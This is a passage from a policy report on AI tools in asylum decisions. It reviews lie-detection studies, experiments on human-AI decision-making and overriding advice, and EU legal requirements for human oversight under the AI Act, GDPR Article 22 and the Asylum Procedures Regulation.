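An officer might rely on a lie detector more sensibly if they knew how accurate it was. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, showed 373 people an invented AI's verdicts on statements about events such as car accidents and operations. The AI was right either 89 or 54 per cent of the time. The false statements mixed lies into a real experience, which makes them more like asylum accounts than most laboratory lies are.

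The researchers measured the chance that a judge would rate a random true statement as more truthful than a random lie. For the good AI, this was 90 per cent when it worked alone and 76 per cent after people had adjusted its verdicts. For the bad AI, it was 54 per cent, and people's adjustments made no significant difference. People using the good AI did much better than unaided people usually do, but worse than the AI alone.

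People moved furthest from the AI's score when it was very confident that someone was lying. Loconte and colleagues attribute this partly to the social cost of accusing someone and partly to overconfidence. Some of the gap may also come from people who ignored the AI and always put the slider near the middle, since that would put them furthest from its most extreme scores. That wouldn't explain why people resisted accusations more than verdicts of "truthful", so reluctance to accuse probably played a part. But PsyPost notes that participants weren't rewarded for accuracy and their mistakes had no consequences for anyone.

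Bad automated advice can also do more damage than it did there. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, asked people to spot lies in transcripts from a game show. People who relied on a poor AI without knowing how poor it was did worse than they would have done alone. Telling them its true accuracy undid the harm, and a good AI improved their judgements. An agency that introduced a lie detector would therefore need to tell officers how often it was wrong.

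### Why asylum testimony is harder to judge

Officers can learn little about a program's accuracy on accounts of persecution from its accuracy on statements about weekend plans. People have no universal way of behaving when they lie. *Unobtrusive deception detection*, a chapter on the technology, explains that their behaviour depends on the stakes, the interviewer's power over them and the style of questioning. A liar in the weekend-plans experiments could lose a couple of pounds, while an asylum applicant may be deported to the people who tortured them. Honest applicants face that danger as much as dishonest ones.

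Trauma can affect the features these programs use. In the study of refugees from Kosovo and Bosnia described earlier, people who had no obvious reason to lie changed details between interviews. An applicant may also leave out a rape, give a flat list of events, or stop in the middle of a sentence. Software trained on calm volunteers may treat a short or broken account as a sign of lying. Nobody knows how often this would happen, because nobody has tested these programs on traumatised people whose accounts were independently confirmed.

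Culture and language create further difficulties. Loconte and colleagues cite earlier work in which some verbal signs of lying carried over to new subjects within the same language but not to other languages. If an interpreter summarises an applicant's answers, a program that counts details would miss those the interpreter left out, and the applicant would look less honest. Video analysis has a similar problem, since an applicant waiting for a translation may look away from the officer or react several seconds after the question.

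Training a program on real asylum interviews wouldn't solve this, because the available labels would mostly be officers' own credibility findings. Reliable labels are rare even in research. Only 12 per cent of the reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed used statements whose truth researchers could fully verify.

### Lies inside a true claim

Even a program that recognised every lie couldn't determine who needs protection. In the protest case, the police really held the woman and later went to her parents' house. But a smuggler threatened her and the cousin who travelled with her, so she lies and says she travelled alone. The program correctly flags that answer. If the officer then decides that she is a liar and disbelieves the arrest as well, she is wrongly refused protection.

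People lie in asylum interviews for many reasons that have little to do with the danger at home. They may be ashamed, afraid for a relative, or following bad advice from someone in the queue. Honest people also include false details in accounts they believe to be true, as Loconte and colleagues point out, and liars draw on real experiences. A single verdict on the whole interview hides these differences. A score for each answer is better, but in six of O'Shea and colleagues' nine tests the software misjudged part of an honest person's interview, so an officer looking for a suspicious answer would often find one even in an honest interview.

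An applicant can also be sincere without being in danger. If a neighbour wrongly tells a man that the police want him, he may believe it and pass the lie detector. The officer has to find out what happened and what would happen if the man returned, and his sincerity is only one piece of evidence for either.

### Software that helps with the questions

A program can instead help the interviewer ask better questions, without judging whether the person is lying. Ashby built software that does this and describes it in a University of Sussex thesis. It supports a method called Controlled Cognitive Engagement, in which the interviewer asks a wide range of detailed questions. These are meant to make liars think harder and to make their behaviour more likely to change noticeably. In a job-interview study, novice interviewers using the software caught 68.8 per cent of deceivers, about twice the share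 caught in two comparison groups without it, and wrongly suspected fewer honest people.

A program that prompts the officer to ask a question is closer to hybrid intelligence than one that gives a score to accept or reject, because the applicant's answer gives the officer new evidence. It also addresses a known failing in British asylum interviews, where officers often left doubts about credibility unresolved. But questions that make a liar think harder may also exhaust a traumatised applicant. Results from job interviews can't show how many honest refugees would say less or break off under such questioning, so a trial in asylum interviews would have to measure this before counting how many liars the method caught.

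## Experiments on when people decide better with a machine

In the lie-detection experiments, people who could freely overrule a program lost nearly all of its advantage in accuracy. In some other tasks, people and programs together do better than either alone. No published experiment appears to have compared officers' decisions on asylum claims with and without a machine's output. The British pilot came closest, but it was small and apparently not randomised. The findings below therefore come from other areas, including immigration detention in the United States and refugee placement in Switzerland.

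### The arithmetic of following and overruling

Suppose an officer has to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a certificate is genuine, and a tool suggests an answer. The officer can end up right by following a correct suggestion or by rejecting a wrong one. Let *a* be the tool's accuracy, *c* the share of its correct suggestions that the officer follows, and *w* the share of its wrong suggestions that the officer follows. The pair's accuracy is

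*ac* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *w*).

If a tool is right 80 per cent of the time, and an officer follows 90 per cent of its correct suggestions and 70 per cent of its wrong ones, the officer using the tool will be right 78 per cent of the time (0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.78). For an officer who is right 65 per cent of the time alone, that is a gain of 13 points, but it is still 2 points below the tool alone.

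Augmentation means that the pair beats the person alone, as it does here. Synergy means that it beats both the person alone and the machine alone, which it fails to do. Out of 100 cases, the officer corrects six of the tool's 20 mistakes but rejects eight of its 80 correct answers. The pair beats the tool only if

(1 − *a*)(1 − *w*) > *a*(1 − *c*),

that is, if the officer corrects more answers than they spoil. Since this tool's correct answers outnumber its mistakes four to one, the officer must be more than four times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. This officer is only three times as likely.

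An officer who can't tell the tool's good answers from its bad ones follows both equally often. If the officer follows 90 per cent of the answers, the pair scores 74 per cent. If the officer follows 70 per cent, the pair scores 62 per cent, which is worse than the officer alone. General distrust of a good tool can therefore lead to worse decisions than having no tool.

Augmentation is the minimum test for a decision that an officer has to make anyway. Synergy matters more for smaller jobs, such as transcribing a recording, which an agency could leave entirely to a person or a program.

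### A hundred experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments yielded 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

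| Comparison | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Same, creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Same, person stronger alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Same, AI stronger alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (augmentation), but not better than whichever of the two did best alone (synergy). The estimate of augmentation may be too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that experiments in which AI helped people were more likely to be published. They found no such signs for synergy.

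In a decision task, people choose from a fixed set of options, as an officer does when granting or refusing a claim. In a creation task, they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Drafting interview questions is closer to a creation task. The gain for creation tasks is based on only 34 effects and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant.

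The most important factor was whether the person or the AI was more accurate alone. One research team used the same set-up for several tasks. In each of the two described here, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time. People scored 55 per cent alone and 69 with the AI at spotting fake hotel reviews, and 81 per cent alone and 90 with the AI at identifying birds. To reach 90, they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 mistakes in every 100 pictures. With the reviews, they replaced more of the AI's right answers with wrong ones than they corrected.

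Malone's explanation, reported in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, is that people who are better than the AI at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust it. This is plausible, but the meta-analysis didn't test it directly, and the tasks differed in other ways. Someone who knows birds can see from the picture that the AI is wrong, but a fake review may contain nothing that shows it is fake, and many asylum accounts are similarly hard to judge from their content alone.

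The averages don't reliably predict what would happen in any particular office, because results varied greatly between experiments and chance explains almost none of the variation. The search for studies ended in June 2023, before most experiments with today's language models. Stronger models could help people more, but they also move more tasks into the last row of the table, where the person and AI together fell furthest behind the AI alone.

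In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, so that people and AI each did a separate part. Their average result was slightly positive, but far too uncertain to show that dividing the work is better. This arrangement remains the least tested, although it resembles the proposals in which a program searches country reports and an officer questions the applicant.

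### Whether people can learn when to overrule

The typical experiment in the meta-analysis gave people a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and never told them the right answers, so they had little chance to learn when the AI was likely to be wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human-AI synergy*, argue that this makes the results too pessimistic. They reanalysed the same 74 papers and found that only ten included conditions that gave people the correct answer after each case.

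With this feedback, the pair did slightly better than the stronger partner alone (*g* = 0.12), and without it slightly worse (*g* = −0.17), though the true effect could be zero in either case. The data are about 2.4 times as likely if feedback matters as if it doesn't, which is weak evidence that it matters.

The pattern was clearer when the AI also explained its answers. Explanations were associated with a loss when people got no feedback (−0.31) and a gain when they did (0.30). Here the data favour an effect of feedback by 21 to one. Berger and colleagues suggest that an explanation helps mainly when people can find out whether the AI was right. Someone who never finds out may be persuaded by explanations that merely sound good.

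Even the 21-to-one result needs caution. Only 24 effects came from conditions with both explanations and feedback, and the estimated benefit of feedback ranges from nothing to almost a full standard deviation. No experiment in the set randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, so the experiments with feedback may have used tasks that are easier to learn. The direction of the result held when Berger and colleagues checked the other characteristics coded in the meta-analysis one at a time, but this can't rule out differences that nobody recorded.

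They also looked at individual answers in three studies. People learned to agree more with an AI that was better than they were, provided the task gave them useful signals. This learning can bring the person and AI together up to the AI's level. To do better than the AI, people also have to learn which of its answers to reject.

### Caseworkers, police officers and judges

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested 125 caseworkers from charities in Los Angeles who help people apply for food aid but don't decide the claims. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules, and most also saw a suggestion that appeared to come from a chatbot. The researchers had fixed the suggestions in advance to set the chatbot's accuracy at anywhere from 53 to 100 per cent.

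Caseworkers without suggestions got 49 per cent right. Those with the worst chatbots got about 57 per cent right, and those with the best, which were right at least 96 per cent of the time, got about 76 per cent. The best chatbots therefore raised accuracy by about 27 points, but caseworkers using them would have scored about 20 points higher still by copying every answer. Caseworkers who received suggestions reported following about 70 per cent of them, and this hardly varied with the chatbot's quality. Their guesses about the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its actual accuracy.

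Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most on easy questions, which at least three-quarters of unaided caseworkers had answered correctly. Accuracy on these fell by about two-thirds, for example from 75 to 25 per cent. Even if every correct suggestion led to a correct answer, the chatbot would have to be right at least two-thirds of the time on such questions to match unaided caseworkers. On hard questions, a correct suggestion raised accuracy from 22 to 68 per cent. If officers respond similarly, someone who handles Afghan claims every day has less to gain and more to lose from an AI search of country information than a colleague handling a first claim from Eritrea.

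People with firm views may use advice differently. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) showed 124 Dutch police officers a mock system that recommended how to fence off the area of a crime. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Selten and colleagues conclude that such officers can correct a faulty system, but that a fair system is unlikely to correct their biases. In an asylum office, a summary that mentions a contradiction might strengthen an officer's existing suspicion, while one that resolves the contradiction might have less effect.

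Other Dutch experiments tested whether people follow advice selectively when it fits a stereotype. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more inclined to follow an algorithm than a human expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. But they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from a person or an algorithm. Dutch civil servants did not show this pattern in a later test. That test took place soon after a national scandal over a discriminatory system for policing childcare benefits, which may have made them more careful.

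American volunteers followed advice much more readily in a hiring task. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose candidates for interview from short sets of CVs. Without advice, or with unbiased advice, they chose white and non-white candidates equally often. When the simulated AI's recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured the same group up to 90 per cent of the time. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor were sometimes influenced by them.

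The volunteers were choosing between similarly qualified candidates, so they had little reason of their own to prefer one, whereas the police officers had an opinion before they saw the advice. An asylum officer may have little basis for an opinion about an unfamiliar country but already have one about the applicant's credibility. The same officer could then rely too much on a country search and too little on a program whose output contradicts their suspicion of the applicant.

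Field studies of judges have found smaller effects than the laboratory experiments did. American courts use risk scores to predict whether a defendant will miss a hearing or commit another crime. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports a randomised trial of one such score, in which receiving its recommendations did not change how often judges made wrong decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on bail, sentencing and parole and found that such tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. Judges often override the tools' recommendations, and there is little evidence on when overriding them improves decisions.

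### When officers overrule in only one direction

Immigration officers in the United States followed their tool much more closely than judges did, at least when it recommended detention. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses software to advise officers on whether to detain someone. On 5 June 2017, the agency changed the software so that it could never recommend release. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions just before and after the change and found that releases fell from about 10 per cent of decisions to about 5 per cent. The officers were handling real cases, but they were deciding on detention, not protection.

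Before the change, officers overrode well over half of the recommendations to release someone. They almost never overrode a recommendation to detain, before or after. Hausman suggests that this may reflect officers' lack of independence, since they answer to supervisors, who became more likely to overrule them when they released someone against the tool's advice. *The Human Factor*, another study of the tool, also found that the context in which officers work affects how they use it.

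The direction of overrides can matter more than their number. Suppose 50 of 100 asylum applicants qualify for protection, and a hypothetical tool gives the right recommendation for 80 per cent of those who qualify and 80 per cent of those who don't. Officers override half of its recommendations in one direction, without being able to tell which are wrong. Counting a wrongful refusal as nine times as bad as a wrongful grant, as before, gives these results:

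| What officers do | Accuracy | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful grants | Loss at nine to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow every recommendation | 80% | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Override half the grants | 65% | 30 | 5 | 275 |
| Override half the refusals | 65% | 5 | 30 | 75 |

The decisions in the middle and bottom rows are equally accurate, but those in the middle row do almost four times as much harm. Officers who behaved as ICE's did would produce results close to those in the middle row. The officers in the bottom row do less harm than the tool, although they have no information that the tool lacks.

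The ICE case also shows that an agency can change its decisions by changing its software. But the effect isn't always the intended one. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, gave caseworkers in public employment agencies predictions of how long each jobseeker would stay unemployed, hoping the caseworkers would put more effort into those at risk of long-term unemployment. The caseworkers changed their behaviour, but not in that way.

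### A Swiss trial with the asylum authority

The best result from an asylum authority concerns what happens to refugees after they arrive. In *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*, Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026) worked with the Swiss migration authority, whose officers assign refugees to the country's cantons. In about 2,000 cases between 2020 and 2023, the trial randomly gave officers either a suggested canton chosen by an algorithm to maximise employment or one drawn at random within the same quotas. Neither officers nor refugees knew which kind of suggestion it was, and officers could reject either kind.

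Over the first three years, adults whose cases received the algorithm's recommendation were employed for 24.5 per cent of months, compared with 22.3 per cent for the others. The difference was only just statistically significant. It grew over time, and after three years the share of cases with at least one adult in work was about five percentage points higher.

This is good evidence that a machine's advice can improve real decisions in an asylum authority. But officers received a recommendation in every case and usually followed it, so the trial compared good advice with random advice. It didn't measure what the officers added, or how they would have done with no advice. Decisions about where to place refugees are also much easier to test than decisions about whether to grant protection. The authority can look up whether a refugee found work, and an algorithm can compare thousands of earlier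 placements, which no officer could do.

### Testing the remedies

One proposed safeguard is to make officers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. In laboratory experiments, this kind of design has reduced over-reliance on the machine, though people tend to dislike it. The Dutch police experiment suggests that officers who have already committed to an answer may reject the machine's even when it is correct. None of the experiments with officials described here measured whether the benefit outweighs this drawback.

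Recording the first judgement also shows where the officer and the tool disagree. Suppose again that the officer is right 65 per cent of the time and the tool 80 per cent, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree in 59 per cent of cases, and are right in 88 per cent of those. In the other 41 per cent, the tool is right about 68 per cent of the time. If a second person reviews those cases and is right more often than that, the combined process is more accurate than the tool alone. A second officer who is also right 65 per cent of the time would fall just short, so the reviewer needs new information, such as the original recording or the applicant's answer to another question.

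Explanations of the machine's advice have been disappointing in experiments. They made no significant difference to synergy in the meta-analysis or to the Dutch police officers' trust, and Selten and colleagues cite an earlier study in which explanations persuaded people to follow wrong advice. The reanalysis suggests that explanations work better with feedback, but an agency would need to test this before relying on it.

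Links to the source passage let an officer check an answer instead of judging whether it sounds right. Gosciak and colleagues recommend quoting the rules word for word, but they had not yet tested whether this improves accuracy. Earlier work they cite found that references increased people's trust, which would be harmful if people trusted a wrong answer more because of a reference they had not checked.

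The pair could be more accurate than the tool alone if officers open the links. In the first example, the pair was wrong in 22 per cent of cases. If the officer opens the source in a share *s* of cases, chosen at random, and the source always settles the question, the pair's accuracy becomes 0.78 + 0.22*s*. This passes the tool's 80 per cent once the officer checks about one answer in eleven. Real sources don't always settle the question, and a tired officer may open none, but no other remedy here requires so little of the officer. It works for a question such as whether a country report mentions arrests after a protest, but not for whether the police came to one particular family's house, which no link can settle.

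A tool can also decline to answer when there is too little evidence. Alsayed (2026), in *When AI Should Not Decide*, tested this with a language model that scored 216 invented job-interview answers. One version classified each answer as evidence that the candidate had a skill, evidence that they lacked it, or too little evidence to say. It made 200 recommendations, nine of which differed from the reference judgement. A stricter version checked the model's quotations and withheld recommendations that changed when an answer was reworded. It made 184 recommendations, seven of which differed from the reference judgement.

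Ten of the 11 recommendations held back by the test for rewording had agreed with the reference. A simpler scoring system had the lowest rate of disagreement, with three out of 154, but it declined to answer most often. AI helped produce the reference judgements, and no human decision-maker took part, so Alsayed's test shows how a tool can abstain but not whether officers would decide better with it.

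Abstaining helps when the officer decides the cases the tool leaves more accurately than the tool would. Suppose a tool is right 90 per cent of the time on three-quarters of cases and 50 per cent of the time on the rest, for an overall accuracy of 80 per cent. If it gives no answer on the difficult quarter, and an officer decides those cases alone with 65 per cent accuracy and accepts the tool's other answers, overall accuracy rises to about 84 per cent. If the officer also gets only half of the difficult cases right, overall accuracy stays at 80 per cent. In asylum interviews, thin evidence makes decisions harder for both the officer and the tool, so an abstention is most useful as a prompt to ask the applicant another question.

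There is also some evidence that training helps. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found less automation bias among cadets at the United States Military Academy than among the general public. It attributes the difference to training in decision-making and AI, but the cadets may already have differed from the public before they were trained. It also warns that reducing automation bias doesn't automatically reduce the opposite tendency to reject an algorithm's advice. In the CV experiment, people who first took a test of their unconscious associations were up to 13 per cent more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job. This effect was small compared with how closely people followed the biased AI.

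### Which conditions an asylum office meets

People and machines together most often did better than either alone when the person was stronger than the machine to begin with. Nobody knows whether officers are better than a machine at deciding whole asylum claims, because there is no set of claims with known correct answers to test them on. An agency could compare them on parts of the work, such as transcription or country research, by giving both the same test. It could then assign each task to whichever did better, or combine the two where they make different mistakes.

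Officers also rarely get the feedback that would teach them when to overrule a tool, because they seldom hear about appeals or what happened to applicants who returned. They do learn some things on the job. *Learning to be unbiased*, a study of 4,141 French asylum applications from 1976 to 2016, found that Christians were more likely than Muslims to get protection when their claims were otherwise similar, but that officers stopped discriminating in this way after about a year. British officers who leave typically do so after about 11 months. The French result also shows only that one irrelevant characteristic stopped affecting officers' decisions, not that they became better at recognising who was in danger.

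An agency can give faster feedback on narrower tasks. The closed cases with flawed summaries, suggested earlier as a test of the British tool, could also be used to train officers. An officer who received one a week, and learned straight afterwards whether they had caught the mistake, would see about 50 in a year, more than in the typical experiment. The training could also provide the missing evidence on feedback if the agency randomly chose which officers received it first.

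Time is harder to provide. *European Asylum Decision-Makers' Beliefs about Cognitive Bias in Refugee Status Determination* (Appiah, Selim and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which asylum decision-makers worked under significant time pressure and heavy workloads. Opening a source, recording a first judgement and taking a second look all use some of the time that the software is supposed to save. In the American chatbot experiment, caseworkers took about as long per question with suggestions as without them, even though they didn't have to type prompts.

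Officers must also feel as free to overrule an unfavourable output as a favourable one. Asylum officers, like ICE officers, often work under supervisors and targets, so they may not feel able to use a formal right to overrule the tool. An agency could check this by counting separately how often officers overrule outputs that help the applicant and outputs that hurt the applicant. If officers overrule almost exclusively one kind of output, they are not correcting the tool's mistakes in the other kind.

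## What the law requires of the human decision-maker

Lawmakers know that people over-rely on software, and they usually respond by requiring a person to supervise it or take the final decision. In the European Union, the AI Act regulates the software and its supervision, data protection law restricts decisions that no person really takes, and a new asylum regulation gives applicants the right to an interview with an official. Britain relies on its own data protection law and on older rules about fair decision-making. The main court rulings concern loans and policing, so applying them to asylum software involves some guesswork.

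### Which tools the AI Act treats as high-risk

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and sets requirements for others that it classifies as high-risk. In asylum, the high-risk class covers lie detectors, software that assesses the risk a person poses, and software that helps officials examine claims and evidence. These tools remain legal unless another law forbids them. The Act bans most software that infers employees' or pupils' emotions but only regulates software that assesses whether an asylum seeker is lying.

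A provider, the company or agency that develops a tool, can't avoid these duties just by involving a human in the decision. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) says that whether a tool is high-risk depends on what the provider intends it to do. It adds that a lie detector may significantly influence an officer who makes the final decision, because of over-reliance and automation bias. The general part of the guidelines, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

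A tool on the high-risk list can still be exempt if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has finished, looks for patterns in past decisions, or prepares material for someone else's assessment. The provider decides whether its own tool qualifies. No exemption is available for profiling, which means automatically evaluating personal aspects such as someone's reliability or movements. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* gives examples:

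| What the tool does | Classification |
|---|---|
| Gives the officer an indicator of truthfulness | High-risk |
| Suggests a region of origin from recorded speech | High-risk |
| Checks an applicant's route or contacts against phone data | High-risk |
| Lists all the location data on a phone without preferring any | May be exempt |
| Identifies discrepancies that matter for credibility | High-risk |
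| Highlights word-for-word differences between statements | Exempt |
| Transcribes, translates or neutrally summarises an interview | Exempt |

Germany's dialect recognition is therefore clearly high-risk. Its phone reports are probably high-risk too, since officers use them to test what applicants say about their origin.

### Can a summary be neutral?

A tool like the British one would probably be exempt if an EU country used it. The Commission accepts summaries as preparatory if they don't suggest an outcome, assess credibility, connect the applicant's statements to the legal test, or introduce anything the applicant didn't say. One of its examples is a "neutral, non-prioritised" summary.

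But a summary has to prioritise. A program that reduces 50 pages to one may, in the invented protest case, leave out the second police visit. Elsewhere in the guidelines, the European Commission treats a tool as high-risk if it uses an applicant's statements to prioritise issues. It also says that regulators must read the exemptions narrowly and that an exempt tool must not materially influence the outcome. On that reading, a tool should be high-risk if an officer reads its summary before the transcript or instead of it.

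The condition about invented material is also unclear. A language model may add an arrest that the applicant never mentioned, but the classification depends on the tool's intended purpose, and no provider intends such errors. A tool could therefore keep its exemption while making the most harmful mistakes.

Collado Lopez argues in a paper for the European Student Think Tank that the rule on profiling keeps software for refugee status determination in the high-risk class. The Commission's examples contradict this for tools that produce summaries, transcripts and translations. Collado Lopez more convincingly warns that self-classification creates a "backdoor" for tools that influence how officers judge credibility.

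The exemption also puts lighter duties on less interactive tools. Suppose a program compares a registration form that mentions detention with a transcript that mentions a charge. The program is exempt if it only highlights the different words, but it becomes high-risk if it suggests asking the woman about the difference, even though that question could save her claim. A summary that repeats "charged" without noting the discrepancy stays exempt. An agency can still use the more helpful program, but the less helpful one is cheaper to introduce.

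Applicants lose several protections when a tool is exempt. Authorities that use a high-risk tool to help decide claims must tell applicants about it and, if they refuse a claim, explain the tool's role in the decision on request. Neither duty applies to exempt tools. The provider must still document why its tool qualifies and register it in an EU database, but the section for asylum systems isn't public. National regulators can demand the documentation, reclassify the tool and impose penalties. An applicant's lawyer can complain to the regulator, but must first find out that the tool exists.

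### From when the rules apply

The duties for high-risk asylum tools were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published less than two weeks before that date, postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards that providers need were late. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring older systems into compliance, but the duties apply sooner if a system's design changes significantly after the 2027 date.

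BAMF has used dialect recognition since 2017, so the software could be in use for 13 years before it has to comply. The deadline also gives agencies a reason to introduce new tools before December 2027, since this could give them up to 32 more months to comply.

The amendments also weakened a duty relevant to over-reliance on AI. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who use AI understand it well enough. They now only have to "take measures to support" that understanding, so an agency could offer a general course without showing that officers learned anything from it.

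### What supervision involves

The Act requires providers to design high-risk tools so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 14, the tool must let its supervisors understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, and "remain aware" of automation bias (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act). The agency that uses the tool must choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority.

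These rules allow an officer to reject a warning about an applicant's dialect but don't require a second person to check it. The Act requires two people to verify a match only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Even then, national or EU lawmakers can waive the requirement in asylum cases if they consider it disproportionate.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise naming one psychological bias in the law. They argue that the duty is hard to enforce and that the Act puts too much of it on providers, although over-reliance also depends on where and how people use a tool. For example, a provider can add an on-screen warning but can't reduce an officer's caseload.

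Awareness is also a weak safeguard by itself. An officer can know all about automation bias and still be unable to tell which summary omits a police visit. The caseworkers in the American food-aid experiment could hardly judge how accurate their chatbot was. A general warning doesn't provide that information, but a measured error rate for the particular task would.

### When a score is already the decision

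Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects, as a refusal of asylum does. A state can authorise such decisions by law, but it must provide safeguards, which usually include the chance to have a person intervene and to contest the result.

After the Court of Justice's *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, an officer's signature may not be enough to take a decision outside Article 22. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan. When a bank refused a loan to someone with a poor score, SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score could itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.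 According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases.

The Court of Justice was concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could not use Article 22 against the company that knew how the score worked. This gap in protection is smaller in asylum cases, because the authority usually runs the tool and decides the claim itself. But the ruling's main point, that a later human step doesn't by itself show that a person made the decision, still applies. Collado Lopez likewise argues that relying too heavily on the tool can turn an officer's decision into an automated one in practice.

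A deception score is the closest asylum equivalent to a credit score. A program might flag 100 of 1,000 applicants as liars, and officers might refuse 95 of those 100 and 450 of the other 900. If refusing a flagged applicant and granting asylum to an unflagged one both count as agreement, the officers' decisions match the program's output in only 545 of 1,000 cases. Officers refuse almost everyone the program flags, but the overall rate makes them seem to pay it little attention. Poor credit scores in *SCHUFA* were also almost always followed by refusals, so an agency should count the decisions on flagged applicants separately.

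Even the 95 refusals don't prove that officers relied on the score, because other evidence might have led them to refuse the same people. To test this, the agency could hide the score in randomly chosen cases. If officers still refused 90 of every 100 flagged applicants, the score would have changed few decisions. If they refused only 50, it would account for nearly half of the 95 refusals. The court set no percentage for "draws strongly", but this comparison would give judges much better evidence than an officer's assurance.

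A dialect probability is a harder case because it concerns one fact rather than the whole asylum claim. BAMF's officers described the results as imprecise and chose when to use them, which suggests that they don't generally draw strongly on them. But when nearly all Syrians qualify for protection and a Jordanian doesn't, a finding about origin can settle the asylum claim. If an officer rejects someone's claim to be Syrian mainly because of a dialect result, and refuses protection for that reason, the argument from *SCHUFA* becomes strong.

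Article 22 probably doesn't cover an interview summary, even if the officer reads nothing else. The summary gives no probability and proposes no outcome, so the officer still has to decide whether the story is true and whether it meets the legal test. The program does choose which facts the officer judges, and that is a serious problem, but choosing facts isn't the same as deciding the claim. If it were, a colleague's notes would also count as a decision. Rules on accurate records and the right to comment deal with omissions more directly.

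### The interview and the right to answer

Those rights come mainly from the European Union's Asylum Procedures Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1348* (2024), which has applied since June 2026. Before an authority rules on the substance of a claim, it must offer the applicant a personal interview and a chance to explain missing details or contradictions. There are a few exceptions, such as when the evidence already justifies granting the claim or the applicant is unfit to be interviewed.

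Staff of the asylum authority must normally conduct the interview, and they may not wear a military or police uniform. An animated guard like the one in the iBorderCtrl project could not lawfully replace them, even if it were shown without a uniform. The Regulation also requires an interpreter when the applicant and the interviewer need one. It refers to interpreters' training and lets applicants ask for one of a particular sex, so it evidently means human interpreters. A government that used only translation software would face a strong legal challenge if it refused the claim. The legal risk would be lower if it granted refugee status, because it could then have skipped the interview.

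The authority must make an audio recording of the interview and put either a transcript or a "thorough and factual report" of it on file. The applicant may see the transcript or report before the decision. Normally, staff must also tell the applicant everything it contains, with an interpreter's help if necessary, and invite corrections. The woman in the protest case could then explain that she had said "held", not "charged".

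The woman's right to see and correct an AI summary of her interview depends on whether the authority uses it as the official report. If it does, she is entitled to see the summary and can object that it omits the second police visit. If the authority also files a transcript and treats the summary as an officer's working aid, the Regulation gives her a right to comment only on the transcript. The summary can then influence the officer without her seeing it. The authority could fix this by sending her both documents.

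The right to comment has a large exception. Staff don't have to ask the applicant for corrections if national law allows the recording or its transcript as evidence on appeal. An applicant in such a country may have to wait for a refusal before anyone listens to the disputed passage. Correcting a mistake on appeal is a poor substitute for correcting it earlier, because it may already have led the officer to doubt other parts of her account.

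The Regulation is less clear about machine results. It gives an applicant a chance to explain contradictions "in his or her statements", but a conflict between a statement and a dialect score isn't quite a contradiction within the statements. The general right to be heard probably covers such conflicts. Collado Lopez cites *Ligue des droits humains*, in which the Court of Justice observed that opaque automated processing can prevent people from understanding the criteria and deciding whether to challenge them. Liontou adds that because refusals need written reasons, authorities should pay particular attention to whether they can explain what a tool did. A refusal letter that mentions "doubts about origin" but not the dialect result gives the applicant nothing specific to answer.

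For phone searches, the Regulation requires authorities to have a necessary and justified purpose, give the applicant their reasons, and record those reasons in the file. These requirements are consistent with the German ruling that BAMF must consider milder means first. A lawyer can also check the recorded reasons, since BAMF can't cite a general policy as its reason for searching a particular phone.

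### Britain and the 2026 legal opinion

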